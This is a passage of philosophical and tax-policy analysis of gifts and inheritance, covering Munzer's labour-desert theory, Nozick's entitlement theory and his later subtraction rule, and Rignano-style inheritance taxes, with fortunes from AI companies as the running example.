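In chapter 13, *Gratuitous transfers*, Munzer (1990) applies the theory to gifts, bequests and the taxes on them. He counts a transfer as gratuitous only if no legal duty requires it, so repaying a debt or paying a court judgment does not qualify.

A gratuitous transfer can still be deserved. In Munzer's example, a woman cares for her dying aunt for six months, and the aunt leaves her $10,000. The law does not require the bequest, but Munzer says it may still be appropriate, because a transfer that is gratuitous in law need not be gratuitous from a moral or personal point of view.

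If the two women had signed a contract for the same care at the same price, the $10,000 would have been a debt, and paying it would not have been a gratuitous transfer. The sum comes to about $385 a week, or a little under $10 an hour for a forty-hour week, so it could pass for modest wages. Six months of nursing might make the niece deserve part of a $10 million bequest of AI shares, but it is hard to believe that she would deserve all of it, which is a thousand times as much for the same work.

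The example also shows that a power to give is useful partly because it lets people repay kindnesses when the law doesn't require them to. But the aunt could use the same power to leave everything to a nephew who never visited, much as the rich grandfather left his fortune to the vicious grandchild. The niece's nursing is a good reason for this bequest, but a weaker one for letting people leave any amount to anyone.

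### From deserving to giving

An argument about gifts can start from the labour-desert principle:

1. People who do good work with a suitable intention deserve a fitting benefit for it.
2. For much work, the fitting benefit is ownership of what it produces or of the money it brings in.
3. Ownership includes a power to give the thing away.
4. A recipient who did no work for the thing lacks this ground for giving it away in turn.

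The premises about work and ownership restate Munzer's principle. The premises about giving extend it and need separate support. If all the premises hold, the founder of an AI company has a labour-based reason to be free to leave her shares to her daughter, but the daughter has no such reason when she wants to leave them to her own son.

Few people would deny that good work deserves something, but how much it deserves is open to doubt, and that amount limits what the rest of the argument can support. Suppose a founder holds shares worth $10 billion and deserves $200 million for her work. Her labour can then support a power to give away at most $200 million. A power to give away the remaining $9.8 billion would need some other justification.

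Waldron asked why good work should bring property instead of praise. Munzer answers that it depends on which benefit best fits the work, compared with other benefits and with what other people get. He would look at effort, ability, luck, achievement and danger, among other things, and in a modern economy also at how much responsibility and leadership a worker showed. Workers may deserve praise, but usually on top of their property or wages.

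Munzer warns against treating deserved property as a reward. If the police offer $25,000 for help catching an escaped prisoner, and a clumsy man knocks the prisoner out by accident, the man may have a right to the money, but it would be odd to say he deserves it. A woman who works alone to meet her own needs may deserve what she makes, although nobody is rewarding her.

The same factors determine which rights of ownership a worker deserves. Munzer says that these need not be "full and exclusive".

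### Could a worker do without the power to give?

Munzer (2011), in *A Bundle Theorist Holds On to His Collection of Sticks*, lists the powers to sell and to bequeath separately in the bundle that makes up ownership, so a legislature could grant one without the other. Munzer (2013), in *Property and Disagreement*, argues that the power to transfer is as central to property as the right to exclude others. Yet sale is a form of transfer, so an owner who could sell but not give would still have a large part of that power.

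A programmer who deserves $1 million for a piece of software might be allowed to spend the money on herself and sell whatever she buys, but not to give anything away. She could buy a boat for $100,000 but couldn't pay $100,000 for her brother's operation. Many people work largely to support a family, and they would find money they could spend only on themselves a poor reward. A higher fee wouldn't make up for this if the programmer wanted the money in order to give it away. Being able to use and sell what one receives is therefore not always a fitting benefit.

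This is a good defence of some power to give, but perhaps not of a very large one. It covers the operation, a child's education and probably a house. A founder who may already give away $50 million has a much weaker complaint if the law stops her from giving $5 billion. In Munzer's view, young children are entitled to benefit from their parents' work, so their support doesn't depend on the parent's power to give, but a founder's forty-year-old son can't rely on that entitlement.

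Locke also limited bequest, according to the legal scholar Kendrick. On this reading, the right to bequeath comes from an owner's power to dispose of property, but the needs of the dead person's dependants come before specific bequests, and a duty of charity limits both bequest and inheritance.

Bequests raise a separate doubt, because the worker is dead when they take effect. Bird-Pollan (2013), in *Death, Taxes and Property (Rights)*, argues that people who acquire property through labour lose their moral claim to it when they die, so society can decide where it goes without violating their moral rights. An obvious reply is that a founder who could have given her shares away the day before she died shouldn't lose that power by dying.

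Halliday (2013), in *Is Inheritance Morally Distinctive?*, examines a related libertarian argument that opponents of inheritance must also condemn ordinary gifts. He finds a difference even from the giver's point of view, because the giver generally gives up less by leaving property in a will than by using it in other ways. A founder who gives away shares at fifty may lose decades of income from them, whereas one who leaves them by will can enjoy that income until she dies. Still, bequests can matter a great deal to workers, since some people work mainly for the sake of what they will leave behind.

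### What the recipient receives

In law, a recipient usually gets everything the giver had. Wesley Hohfeld, the legal theorist whose categories Munzer uses, explained in 1913 that an owner who transfers a thing ends her interest in it and creates "a new and corresponding interest" in the recipient. (The Ames Foundation's *An Introduction to the Modern Philosophy of Property* reprints the passage.) Munzer likewise says that the beneficiaries of a will acquire various powers over the assets.

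But a person can receive a power without the reason that justified it. The founder's work justified her power to give the shares away, and her daughter did none of that work. If the daughter may give the shares to her own son, something else must justify it. Her interest in the shares also doesn't have to be as large as her mother's was. A founder can already leave shares in trust, so that her daughter receives the dividends for life and a hospital gets the shares afterwards.

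The founder might object that limiting her daughter also limits her, because she can no longer make her daughter a full owner if the daughter can't pass the shares on. This is true, and anyone who wants to restrict the daughter has to accept that the founder's power to give was never complete. How much that matters depends on why the founder deserved the power. If she deserved it so that she could look after the people she cares about, she keeps most of it. Her daughter can still live on the money, and the founder can still leave something directly to her grandson.

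The argument can cover buyers, even though they didn't do the original work either. A nurse who buys $20,000 of the founder's shares with her wages exchanges one return on her labour for another. The founder also needs buyers to have full ownership, because few people would pay full price for shares they could never pass on.

Some people who receive gifts have worked for them. If the niece deserved her $10,000, she has the same ground for giving it to her son as any other worker has. A founder's daughter who ran the company for ten years would also have a claim based on her own work, though probably not to everything she inherited. Munzer leaves room for such claims because he thinks labour can make people deserve property long after somebody first acquired it.

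An heir who did no work may also have a ground for giving that doesn't depend on labour. Under Nozick's original theory, anyone who received a thing by a just transfer from someone entitled to it became entitled to it too, however many times it had changed hands. Munzer notes that Nozick later had second thoughts.

Large inheritances are hard to reconcile with one modest version of the labour theory. In an encyclopedia article, Waldron cites Munzer for the idea that only private property offers a system in which the idle do not profit at the expense of the industrious, yet an heir to an AI fortune could be idle for life. Still, the case against idle people's claims gives only limited support for taxing the inheritance. The daughter has no general entitlement to benefit from her mother's work, but neither do members of the public who did none of it. Unlike the man under the tree, she also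 isn't demanding anything, because her mother chose to give her the shares. Showing that the public has a better claim than she does requires an argument from utility or from justice and equality.

Under the three principles, a gift tax would be easier to justify, other things being equal, when the giver didn't earn the money through labour. Suppose a founder whose work made her deserve $50 million gives $5 million of it to her brother. Her labour is a reason not to tax the gift, but the needs of people who lack a minimum of property are a reason to tax it, and could outweigh her labour. If the brother later gives the $5 million to a friend, he can't appeal to labour, so that reason against the tax no longer applies. Efficiency might still be a reason against it, for instance if the tax would lead him to spend the money on himself instead of investing it.

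## Nozick on what earners may leave and heirs may not

An heir who did no work for a fortune needs a justification other than labour for the right to give it away. The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick offered one in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which defends a minimal state that does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud. Fifteen years later he proposed a tax that would let heirs pass on only what they had added to their inheritance.

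### Entitlement without desert

Nozick's theory of property has three principles. Just acquisition covers things that nobody owns yet, such as a stick in a forest that someone whittles into a spear. Just transfer covers things that already belong to someone, and it requires the owner to part with them voluntarily. Rectification covers what should happen when people have broken the other two principles, for instance by stealing. Nozick built acquisition and transfer into a definition, which runs roughly as follows:

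1. A person who acquires a holding by just acquisition is entitled to it.
2. A person who acquires a holding by just transfer, from someone entitled to it, is entitled to it.
3. Nobody is entitled to a holding except by repeated applications of 1 and 2.

If everyone is entitled to what they have, the distribution is just, however unequal. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick (1938—2002)* points out, a lazy person with good luck may then justly have more than a hard worker with bad luck, and a repulsive person may have a higher income than a saint.

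Nozick added a condition, adapted from Locke, that taking something into ownership must not leave other people worse off than if it had stayed unowned. He thought that patents mostly meet this condition, because the invention wouldn't exist without the inventor. But a patent harms anyone who later invents the same thing independently. Nozick wanted independent inventors to be free to use and sell their own work, and he suggested that a patent should last about as long as someone else would have taken to make the discovery. For the Boston and Leeds laboratories, that would be three months instead of twenty years. Boston would collect about $1.25 billion before Leeds could compete, instead of $100 billion. A developer that appeals to Nozick's theory may be entitled to much less under it than current law allows.

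Nozick's theory doesn't rest on desert. He called a principle "patterned" if it requires people's holdings to vary with something like their need, effort or moral merit, and "to each what he deserves" is one such principle. His best-known argument against patterned principles is about the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. It starts with any distribution you consider just, perhaps equal shares. Over a season, a million fans each pay an extra 25 cents to watch Chamberlain play, and he ends up with $250,000. The new distribution no longer fits the pattern, but every fan paid voluntarily, with money that was theirs to spend. Nozick asks how the second distribution can be unjust if the first was just. To preserve the pattern, a government would have to stop people from making such payments or keep taking the money back.

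One reply is to accept the second option. In a 2013 blog post, *The late Nozick warmed up to coercive violence*, Bruenig doesn't see why constant intervention is a serious objection, since governments also have to intervene constantly to enforce property rights.

Gifts upset a pattern of desert even more easily than ticket sales do. Suppose that on Monday everyone has exactly what they deserve. On Tuesday a surgeon gives $10,000 to her idle brother, so she now has less than she deserves and he has more. Anyone who thinks people deserve their property, and also deserve to be able to give it away, has to accept that other people will soon have property they don't deserve. Nozick could accept this easily because he never claimed that people deserve their property. He similarly replied to Rawls's argument that nobody deserves their natural talents by saying that people may be entitled to their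 talents, and to what they earn with them, whether or not they deserve them.

The definition treats earners and heirs alike. If a founder is entitled to her shares and leaves them to her daughter, the second clause makes the daughter entitled to them too, and the same applies to every later transfer. Since Nozick assumed that a transfer passes on full ownership, the daughter may give the shares away as freely as her mother did.

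That assumption is easy to miss in the Chamberlain example. Nozick lets his opponent choose how much each person has at the start, but he assumes that they own it outright, with an unlimited right to hand it on. An opponent could instead start from a rule that people may spend their shares and give them away but may not pass on what others have given them. The fans would still pay Chamberlain as they do in Nozick's story, and he could keep his $250,000 and leave it to his daughter. She could live on it but not leave it to her own children.

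### The subtraction rule

The proposal to limit what heirs may leave comes from a very different kind of book, *The Examined Life* (Nozick, 1989), which collects Nozick's thoughts on subjects such as dying, love and happiness. In the introduction, he writes that his earlier political view now seems to him "seriously inadequate", and he lists among his questions whether inherited wealth should pass through many generations. He takes up that question in the chapter on parents and children.

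The chapter spends about four pages on inheritance, and Bruenig notes that Nozick modifies the proposal several times. In the simplest version, a person may leave only what they own at death minus the amount they inherited. Someone who inherited 5 and dies with 8 may leave 3, and the state takes the other 5. More generally, a person who inherited *I* and dies with *W* may leave *W* − *I*, or nothing if *I* is larger than *W*.

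Suppose a founder who inherited nothing dies with $1 billion. She may leave all of it to her daughter. If the daughter lives on the income and dies with the same $1 billion, she may not leave any of it to her son. If she builds the fortune up to $1.4 billion, she may leave him $400 million, even if the growth was only interest on her mother's money. But the rule limits what heirs pass on, not how many generations a creator may provide for, so the founder could have left $500 million directly to her grandson.

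Fleischer (2025), in *A New Look at Old Money*, lists Nozick with the socialist Eugenio Rignano and the egalitarian Daniel Halliday among the thinkers who have taken up the idea of taxing old money more heavily than new. It is surprising to find a libertarian in this group, but Nozick's proposal, like his earlier theory, is based on the history of the wealth. An ordinary estate tax depends on how much a person leaves, whereas under the subtraction rule a self-made billionaire pays nothing and the heir to a modest house may pay its full value.

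The simple rule can also take money that an heir earned. A teacher might inherit $50,000, lose it all when a friend's business fails, and then save $30,000 from her salary. When she dies, the rule subtracts the $50,000 she inherited from the $30,000 she saved and leaves her children nothing. If the purpose is to let people leave what they have earned, the rule should subtract only the inherited wealth that a person still has. That would be fairer to the teacher, but it would give heirs a reason to spend their inheritance first and save their wages.

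Nozick gives three reasons for treating earners and heirs differently, which concern relationships, earning and creating, and equality. He presents them together, but they don't all support the same limit.

### Heirs who love their own children

Nozick's argument from relationships is that a bequest expresses love and strengthens the bond between giver and recipient. According to *examined life* (2009), an online summary of the book, Nozick sees children as part of a parent's wider identity, which a bequest can mark. But as wealth moves down the generations, it reaches people the original giver never knew, so it can no longer express a bond between them.

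This is true of the founder and a great-grandson born after her death. But by then the boy's mother is the one making the bequest, and she may love him as much as the founder loved her own children. If expressing love is a good reason for letting people leave property, it applies to heirs as well. It may even be stronger when the property has long been in the family, since a man who gives his daughter her great-grandfather's watch can express something that he couldn't with a new one.

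Nozick could answer that an heir can show love in other ways, including by leaving whatever she has earned herself. This is a fair point about an heir with a good career, but it is less persuasive for one who spent thirty years looking after a disabled son and never had a salary. She has an unusually close bond with him and unusually good reason to provide for him, yet under the simple rule she may not leave him any of her inheritance.

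The rule also fails to track how close the founder was to the people who receive her wealth. It lets a founder who has quarrelled with all her relatives leave everything to a second cousin she has never met. Now suppose she leaves her shares to her grandson's mother on the understanding that they will go to him one day. The grandson lives in the founder's house, and she knows and loves him, so Nozick's worry about strangers doesn't arise. The rule would still stop his mother from bequeathing him the shares. The founder can avoid this by naming him in her will, though she may have good reasons not to leave so much wealth to a twelve-year-old.

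Relationships therefore help explain why people should have some power to leave property, but not why earners should have more of that power than heirs.

### What a creator puts into wealth

Nozick's point about earning and creating fits the rule much better. He suggests that wealth is special to the person who created it because they have put something of themselves into it. The daughter did not make the fortune, so it doesn't express her in the same way.

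A passage on art in the book's introduction makes this idea easier to understand. Comparing novels with films, Nozick suggests that, other things being equal, a work gains in richness and meaning as its maker puts more careful thought into it. He adds that he isn't proposing a labour theory of value, since talent and inspiration also matter. A novel could carry something of its author in this way, but it is harder to see how $1 billion in an index fund could. A founder may have shaped her company for twenty years, but if she sells it and leaves the money to her daughter, the company belongs to the buyer and the money looks like anyone else's.

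Suppose a bond trader despised his job, thought it did nobody any good, and stayed only for the pay. He dies with $50 million. On Nozick's account of creation, his claim seems weaker than that of an amateur painter who put everything she had into pictures nobody would buy. Yet the rule lets him leave the whole $50 million. He may deserve to decide where it goes because he gave up the best years of his life for it, but that is an argument from sacrifice, and it would apply even if he had put nothing of himself into the work.

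An heir can also put a great deal into inherited property and still leave it worth no more than when she received it. Suppose a woman inherits a run-down farm worth $2 million. She rebuilds the barns and improves the soil, but crop prices fall, and the farm is still worth $2 million when she dies. Without her work, it would have been worth almost nothing. She put at least as much of herself into the farm as the trader put into his bonds, but under the rule, she has added nothing.

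The rule also lets people pass on wealth they gained by luck. It subtracts only what a person inherited, so everything else counts as that person's own addition. A man who wins $100 million in a lottery may leave all of it, as may an investor whose $1 million stake in an AI company grew to $500 million, though both gains are windfalls in the everyday sense. If someone objects to enormous AI fortunes because nobody could have earned that much, the subtraction rule doesn't address the objection until the money's first recipients have left it to someone else.

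### Inequalities that continue

Nozick's third reason is that repeated bequests produce "continuing inequalities of wealth and position", which he says "seem unfair" (quoted by Bruenig). Of his reasons, this one would most surprise a reader of his earlier book.

The Chamberlain example leaves out the people this reason concerns. Nozick pointed out that fans who stayed at home still had everything they started with, so they had no complaint about Chamberlain's new wealth. But children born twenty years later never had a share in the original distribution and never decided whether to buy a ticket. If Chamberlain's grandchildren go to better schools and inherit houses while other children start with nothing, the enjoyment that someone else's grandparents got from the basketball does little to justify the difference to those children.

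However, the same complaint applies to the first bequest. A founder's daughter who inherits $1 billion starts with an enormous advantage over the neighbours' daughter, and neither of them did anything to cause it. The neighbours' daughter is at the same disadvantage whether the founder earned the money or inherited it. If inequality at birth were the only consideration, a government should tax the founder's bequest as heavily as the one her daughter later makes.

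Over time, a family that stays rich for five generations may gain political influence and useful friends as well as money, and other people may come to think of its position as permanent. But this is a reason to limit large fortunes. The teacher's $50,000 is too small to have these effects, and a rule based on inequality could exempt it.

The three reasons make more sense if we treat equality as a reason to tax any very large bequest, and earning and love as reasons not to. The founder earned her money and wants to leave it to someone she loves, so she has both reasons against the tax. Her daughter, who inherited the money, has only the second. If love alone isn't enough to outweigh the inequality, but love and earning together are, the government should tax the daughter's bequest and exempt her mother's. Nozick doesn't set out the argument this way, and it is hard to say how he would have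 weighed the reasons. But this is the best case for his rule, because none of the reasons would justify it alone.

How much earners may leave then depends on how much it matters that they earned it. Someone who thinks it matters a lot will agree with Nozick that earners should be able to leave everything, while someone who thinks it matters a little might let the founder leave $50 million free of tax and take a large part of the rest. Nozick doesn't settle which view is better, because he gives no way to measure how much inequality a person's earning can excuse.

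### Whether this is a desert argument

Part of Nozick's proposal looks like a claim about desert. He calls the inheritor a "non-earner", and he thinks the giver has earned the right to mark her relationships by bequest, whether or not the recipients have earned anything. In Feinberg's terms, the founder deserves the power to leave her wealth to others because she earned it. Her daughter lacks that basis for desert, so she doesn't deserve the power to pass on what she inherits.

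But people who deserve something usually deserve a certain amount of it, and the subtraction rule does not depend on how much the founder deserves. She may leave $1 billion whether her work was worth $1 million or $10 billion. Someone who used desert to measure how much she may leave would want to tax the part of her bequest that exceeded what she deserved. That part could be large in Munzer's theory, where desert depends on effort, ability and achievement, among other things.

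The idea that creators put themselves into their wealth is also different from the idea that they deserve a return for their work. It is closer to Locke's notion of mixing one's labour with a thing, which Nozick mocked in 1974. He asked whether someone who pours a can of his own tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea, or has just wasted the tomato juice. In 1989 he gave moral weight to something rather like this mixing. The two views aren't quite inconsistent, since a personal connection could matter for bequests without being how people first come to own things. But the old question still applies. Why does putting herself into the company give the founder a right to decide who owns it after her death, and not merely a good reason to be proud of it?

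So the view contains an argument from desert, or at least from earning, but it also needs the argument from equality. Without some reason to tax bequests, the fact that the daughter didn't earn her money wouldn't justify taxing what she passes on. Plenty of people give away things they didn't earn, and nobody thinks the state should step in when a child passes on a birthday present.

### Contradiction, amendment or competing value

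The proposal appears to contradict the earlier theory. Under the 1974 theory the daughter was entitled to her shares and could leave them to anyone, whereas the 1989 proposal lets the state take them when she dies. Bruenig concludes that Nozick had implicitly given up the idea that people may give their money to whomever they like. Salsman likewise writes in *The Independent Review* that Nozick amended his view that taxation is equivalent to forced labour, and then endorsed inheritance taxes.

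Nozick may have needed to amend his claim about forced labour less than it seems. He argued that a tax on earnings makes people work some of their hours for the state. The daughter spent no hours earning her inheritance, so taking it when she dies doesn't make her work for anyone. The founder did work for it, but she could leave it to the person she chose, and the tax comes a generation later. Nozick could therefore have kept comparing income tax with forced labour while supporting the subtraction rule. He would still have had to explain why the daughter, who was entitled to the shares, could lose them in this way.

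He might have done so by changing the principle of just transfer. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* leaves some room for this because it doesn't spell out its principles in detail. Suppose that a gift or bequest made the recipient the owner for life, with the right to use, sell and spend what she received, but not to leave it to anyone. The daughter would then have no right to leave it that the tax could violate. Nozick could keep the rest of his theory of rights and say that he had been mistaken about this one. But he would need a reason for the change, and the Chamberlain example was meant to rule out reasons based on unequal outcomes.

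Alternatively, he might have decided that the daughter does have the right but that fairness sometimes outweighs it. This seems closer to the tone of the 1989 chapter, where he says the inequalities "seem unfair". In his earlier theory, though, fairness couldn't outweigh a right. Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, explains that for Nozick justice means respecting rights. A grandfather who leaves everything to a vicious grandchild may be acting unfairly without violating anyone's rights, and the Nozick of 1974 would have let him do it. He also denied that the state may impose a sacrifice on one person to benefit others. If fairness to other people's children can outweigh the daughter's right, he had given up a much more important part of his theory than a detail about inheritance.

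Nozick may not have felt he had to choose. In the introduction to *The Examined Life*, he describes his meditations as "a portrait, not a theory" and says he isn't really trying to present positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* traces his real or apparent change of mind in this period to his interest in symbolic utility, roughly the value an act has because of what it expresses. A bequest can express love, and a tax can express a society's concern for people who inherit nothing. But expressive value can't easily justify taxing someone who doesn't share that concern. If the daughter thinks hereditary wealth is perfectly fair, for example, taking her shares expresses other people's values at her expense.

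### What Nozick said in 2001

In July 2001, about six months before he died, Nozick told Julian Sanchez in *Robert Nozick's Final Interview* that he had never stopped calling himself a libertarian, and that in 1989 he had meant only that he was no longer as "hardcore" as before. He thought reports of his "apostasy" were much exaggerated. He blamed them partly on a story about his flat in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where he had used a rent control law against his landlord even though he disapproved of such laws.

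His last book, *Invariances* (2001), supports this account. In it, Nozick describes several layers of ethics, from respecting other people's rights up to caring for and helping them. He thinks all of them matter, but that a society may use force only to uphold respect for rights. In the interview he adds that libertarians never claimed ethics consists only of what the state may enforce.

This makes the inheritance tax harder to reconcile with Nozick's last view, because the state enforces taxes. If heirs have a full right to leave what they inherited, the Nozick of 2001 should oppose the subtraction rule, even if he still found the resulting inequalities unfair. He could urge the daughter to leave her shares to a hospital, but not force her to. The rule is compatible with his last view only if heirs never had that right, which means changing the principle of transfer. Sanchez didn't ask him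 about inheritance, and *examined life* notes that he never disavowed the tax.

The argument about AI fortunes depends less on whether Nozick changed his mind than on whether his reasons are good. A libertarian who rejects inheritance taxes can still cite his 1974 book, and a supporter of such taxes can't refute it by pointing out that he later had doubts. But his later proposal shows that someone can take earners' claims very seriously and still be unsure that heirs share them.

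### Titles that began in injustice

A different objection would affect founders as well as their heirs. According to Nozick's definition, nobody is entitled to a thing unless every step in its history was just. Suppose settlers took a piece of land by force in 1830, and it has since passed through six honest owners, the last of whom sells it to an AI company for a data centre. The first of these owners got the land from someone who wasn't entitled to it, so that owner wasn't entitled to it either. The same is true of every later owner, including the company, even if it paid full price.

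This history is not unusual. In discussing the libertarian case for reparations, Byas quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher Herbert Spencer, who thought nobody could pretend existing titles to land were legitimate, because they came from violence and fraud. Spencer proposed that everyone own the land collectively and lease it to private users. Byas also describes the worry that so much has been stolen that even massive reparations wouldn't put things right.

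Lewis and Usmani (2025), in *The Libertarian Case Against Property*, argue that right-libertarianism implies "astronomically large reparations for historical injustice". They defend a "quasi-trustee" model of what the holders of wealth owe, and apply it to American slavery to estimate how much would have to be repaid. By their estimates, which they say are biased downwards, slavery alone calls the entire stock of global wealth into question.

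A debt can become this large by earning interest. If a slaveholder kept $1,000 in wages that he owed to a labourer in 1860, the debt would have grown to about $3.1 million after 165 years at 5% a year, but only to about $26,000 at 2%. Both figures assume that the money would have stayed invested, though a free labourer would probably have spent most of it on food and rent. On the other hand, both figures leave out everything slaveholders took besides wages, which was much more and can't be measured by any rate of interest.

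Nozick knew that past injustice was a problem for his theory, and he admitted that he had no detailed account of its rectification. He suggested a rough rule for societies where nobody can trace the injustices. If the victims and their descendants are now mostly among the poor, the society might organise itself to make its worst-off group as well off as possible. He also allowed that rectification might require a more extensive state for a while. This is a large concession for a defender of the minimal state, because a government could use it to justify heavy taxes for a long time.

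An essay from the Mises Institute, a libertarian organisation, discusses the political theorist Colin Farrelly, who asks what society could claim to have rectified all its past injustices, as the minimal state seems to require. The essay questions his assumption that a past injustice automatically calls for taxes. This objection is partly right. If a thief's grandson has a stolen painting, he should return it to the family it came from, and nobody else has to pay. But this works only when someone can find the painting and the family. After two centuries, nobody can say which part of a pension fund's shares in an AI company comes from unpaid wages.

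A founder could object that most of her wealth is new, because the AI system didn't exist in 1860 and nobody stole it. That helps, but she built it with capital, land and electricity that other people supplied, and they can't all have had clean titles. It therefore isn't clear how much of the result she is entitled to on Nozick's definition. A thief who carves a stolen block of marble doesn't come to own the statue by carving it, and an honest sculptor who unknowingly bought the block from him isn't entitled to the marble either. But the sculptor has a much better claim to be paid for the work. Desert depends less on clean title than entitlement does, since a person can deserve something for good work even when the materials turn out to have belonged to someone else.

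The objection also doesn't lead to a windfall clause. Reparations would go to the victims of particular injustices or their descendants, not to the public in general. Companies with ordinary profits would also owe reparations if their property had the same history.

The descendants' claims are awkward for Nozick's later view too. If they argue that they would have inherited the unpaid wages, they assume that wealth may pass from the labourer to his children, then to his grandchildren, and so on for five or six generations. The 1974 theory allows this. But if the subtraction rule had always been in force, the labourer could have left his savings to his children, and they couldn't have passed the same money on. His descendants today therefore could not claim the original wages as a lost inheritance, though they could still have other claims, for instance against a government that protected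 slavery, or for harms done to themselves.

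## Taxing wealth when a recipient passes it on

Nozick's subtraction rule resembles a tax that the Italian philosopher Eugenio Rignano proposed about seventy years earlier as a gradual route to socialism. Tax scholars now call any inheritance tax a "Rignano tax" if it falls more heavily on wealth its owner inherited than on wealth its owner created. Supporters disagree about the tax's purpose, and many details of its design depend on which of them is right.

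### Rignano's rates

According to *Property and Inheritance*, a British pamphlet from the early 1920s, Rignano blamed the economic evils of modern society on the separation of workers from the means of production. He wanted the state to acquire the means of production over time. Unlike most socialists, he thought that private property gives people a reason to work and save, and he wanted to keep as much of the right to inherit as was needed to preserve that incentive.

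Rignano proposed taxing each part of an estate according to who had created the wealth. As The Spectator's *Death Duties* (1926) explained to British readers, whatever the dead person had earned or saved would be taxed no more than under existing duties, which Rignano took to be negligible. Wealth the person had inherited from a father would be taxed at 50%, and wealth that had come from a grandfather at 100%. Rignano's *The social significance of the inheritance tax* (1924) presented the plan to American readers, and its translator adapted the second part to American conditions.

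Suppose a founder leaves 100 to her daughter free of tax, and each later generation adds 40 and spends none of its inheritance. The daughter dies with 140. The state takes half of the founder's 100, so her son receives 90. He dies with 130, made up of 50 from the founder, 40 from his mother and 40 of his own. The state takes all of the founder's 50, half of his mother's 40 and none of his own savings, so his child, the founder's great-grandchild, receives 60, none of it from the founder.

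The pamphlet illustrates the idea with a gentler scale that starts at 20% on the first transfer and rises by 20 points each time, reaching 100% on the fifth. On that scale, 19.2 of the founder's 100 would remain after three transfers.

Rignano's scheme gives the daughter a strong reason to build a fortune of her own, since her son will receive all she creates but only half of what she inherited. The 100% rate is harder to defend as an incentive, because the grandson can't leave any of the founder's remaining 50 to his child. He may as well spend it, and the state would then collect nothing. Still, *An Economic Justification for Rignano's Inheritance Tax Proposal* reports simulations in which the scheme produces more social welfare than an ordinary proportional inheritance tax.

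### How old money divides a society

The philosopher Daniel Halliday revived the tax in *The Inheritance of Wealth* (2018). His case is based on economic segregation, in which groups with different amounts of wealth also have very different opportunities, and few people move between groups. It doesn't depend on what anyone has earned or deserves. In a review of the book, Neufeld (2021) warns that large flows of inheritance can turn a democracy into an aristocracy in all but name.

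Money matters here partly because it helps parents give their children other advantages. Halliday distinguishes social capital, such as useful contacts and knowledge of opportunities, from cultural capital, such as the manners and habits that schools and employers reward. Rich parents can afford to work less and spend more time with their children. They can also buy lessons that put a child ahead in the competition for scarce places, and their spending sets a standard that poorer parents feel they have to match.

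Halliday thinks these advantages build up over generations. Suppose an AI founder lived in a rented flat while her daughter was growing up, and became rich later. The daughter inherits in middle age, after her education and most of her career. But her son grows up with private tutors and a mother who knows people who offer internships. His own children will have the tutors, the contacts, and a father who learned the cello as a boy and can help them practise. Halliday thinks any build-up is a reason to tax an old fortune more than a new one of the same size, though he doesn't claim that the build-up is very large.

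Barry, Braun and colleagues (2020) debated the book with Halliday in *Law, Ethics and Philosophy*. Fleischer, a participant, doubted the timing. If the founder dies at 90, her grandson may already be 40, and his mother's inheritance comes too late to pay for his schooling. But a founder who gets rich early can adopt the ways of old money while her daughter is still a child. The second doubt is more serious for AI fortunes, because a founder may become a billionaire within a few years, before her children start school. Her daughter would then have most of the advantages that Halliday expects the grandson to have. Halliday replied that a Rignano tax can apply to the first transfer, as long as it taxes that transfer more lightly than later ones.

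The philosopher Jonathan Wolff raised a different doubt about Britain, where most people with something to leave made the money themselves, often by paying off a mortgage while house prices rose. A Rignano tax would have little effect on these families at first. Wolff would rather close the existing exemptions, since a quarter of British estates worth more than £2 million legally paid no inheritance tax in 2015–16. Halliday answered that people who inherit this money now will later pass it on as a second inheritance. That is true, but the tax would take a generation to have much effect.

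### What Americans think of earned and inherited wealth

Fleischer has since designed a Rignano tax for the United States and argued for it partly because people might accept it. She cites polls in which about half of Americans want to abolish the estate tax, although fewer than one in a thousand of those who died in 2020 left an estate that owed any.

Fleischer's main evidence is a large representative survey by the economist Stefanie Stantcheva. In it, 61% of respondents thought it unfair to tax the estates of hard workers, and 58% thought parents should be able to pass on whatever they wish, even if this makes opportunities unequal. Yet 68% also thought it unfair that children from wealthy families have better amenities, such as schools. At least 29% must therefore hold both the first and third of these views. Fleischer explains this with the legal scholar Zachary Liscow's argument that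 people judge policies in separate "silos" and don't try to make their judgments agree.

A tax that spares the founder and charges her grandson would partly fit both views, but Stantcheva's figures don show how many people would support it. Children whose parents earned their money also go to better schools, so the 68% could be objecting to new wealth as much as old. And people who think parents should be free to pass on whatever they wish may include wealth the parents inherited.

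Fleischer proposes a rate of 0% on first transfers and 40% on later ones. She prefers zero to a low rate because people who object to taxing a family's savings twice object to the tax itself, however small. She chose 40% because it is the current American estate tax rate and is below 50%, where she thinks opposition hardens. She admits the number is arbitrary. Unlike Rignano, she would tax the person who receives the money. Each recipient could inherit perhaps $500,000 or $1 million of old wealth tax-free over a lifetime, and gifts to spouses and charities would be exempt.

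For the largest new fortunes, this would be a big tax cut. A founder who died in 2026 and left $10 billion to her daughter would owe about $4 billion under current law, which exempts the first $15 million. Under Fleischer's plan, nobody would owe anything until the daughter passed the money on. Congress has reduced the number of estates that pay the estate tax by raising the exemption, which removed the smallest taxable estates, and revenue has fallen more slowly than that number. Fleischer suggests this means that exempting more transfers need not destroy the revenue, but a Rignano tax would also exempt the largest estates if their owners were self-made.

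### Who gets the credit for growth

When the daughter dies, the law has to determine how much of her fortune still counts as the founder's. Suppose the founder leaves her 100, which grows at 4% a year for thirty years to about 324. She spends only from her salary and saves 50 of it, which for simplicity earns no return, so she dies with 374. She may leave 274 free of tax if the law counts only the original 100 as inherited, but only 50 if it also counts the growth.

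At 10% a year, the 100 grows to about 1,745 over thirty years, and with the 50 she saved, she dies with about 1,795. She may leave 1,695 if the growth counts as her own, or 50 if it counts as part of what she received. The amount she may leave therefore depends almost entirely on how the growth is treated and very little on her saving.

| Growth per year | Fortune at death | Exempt if only the original 100 counts as inherited | Exempt if growth at 4% counts as inherited | Exempt if all growth counts as inherited |
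|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 374 | 274 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 1,795 | 1,695 | 1,471 | 50 |

Rignano and Halliday subtract only the original sum in their examples, as Nozick did. Fleischer objects that this credits heirs with inflation. If someone inherited $10 million in 1993 and it only kept up with prices, it would have been worth about $22.7 million in 2025, and the extra $12.7 million would count as wealth the heir had created.

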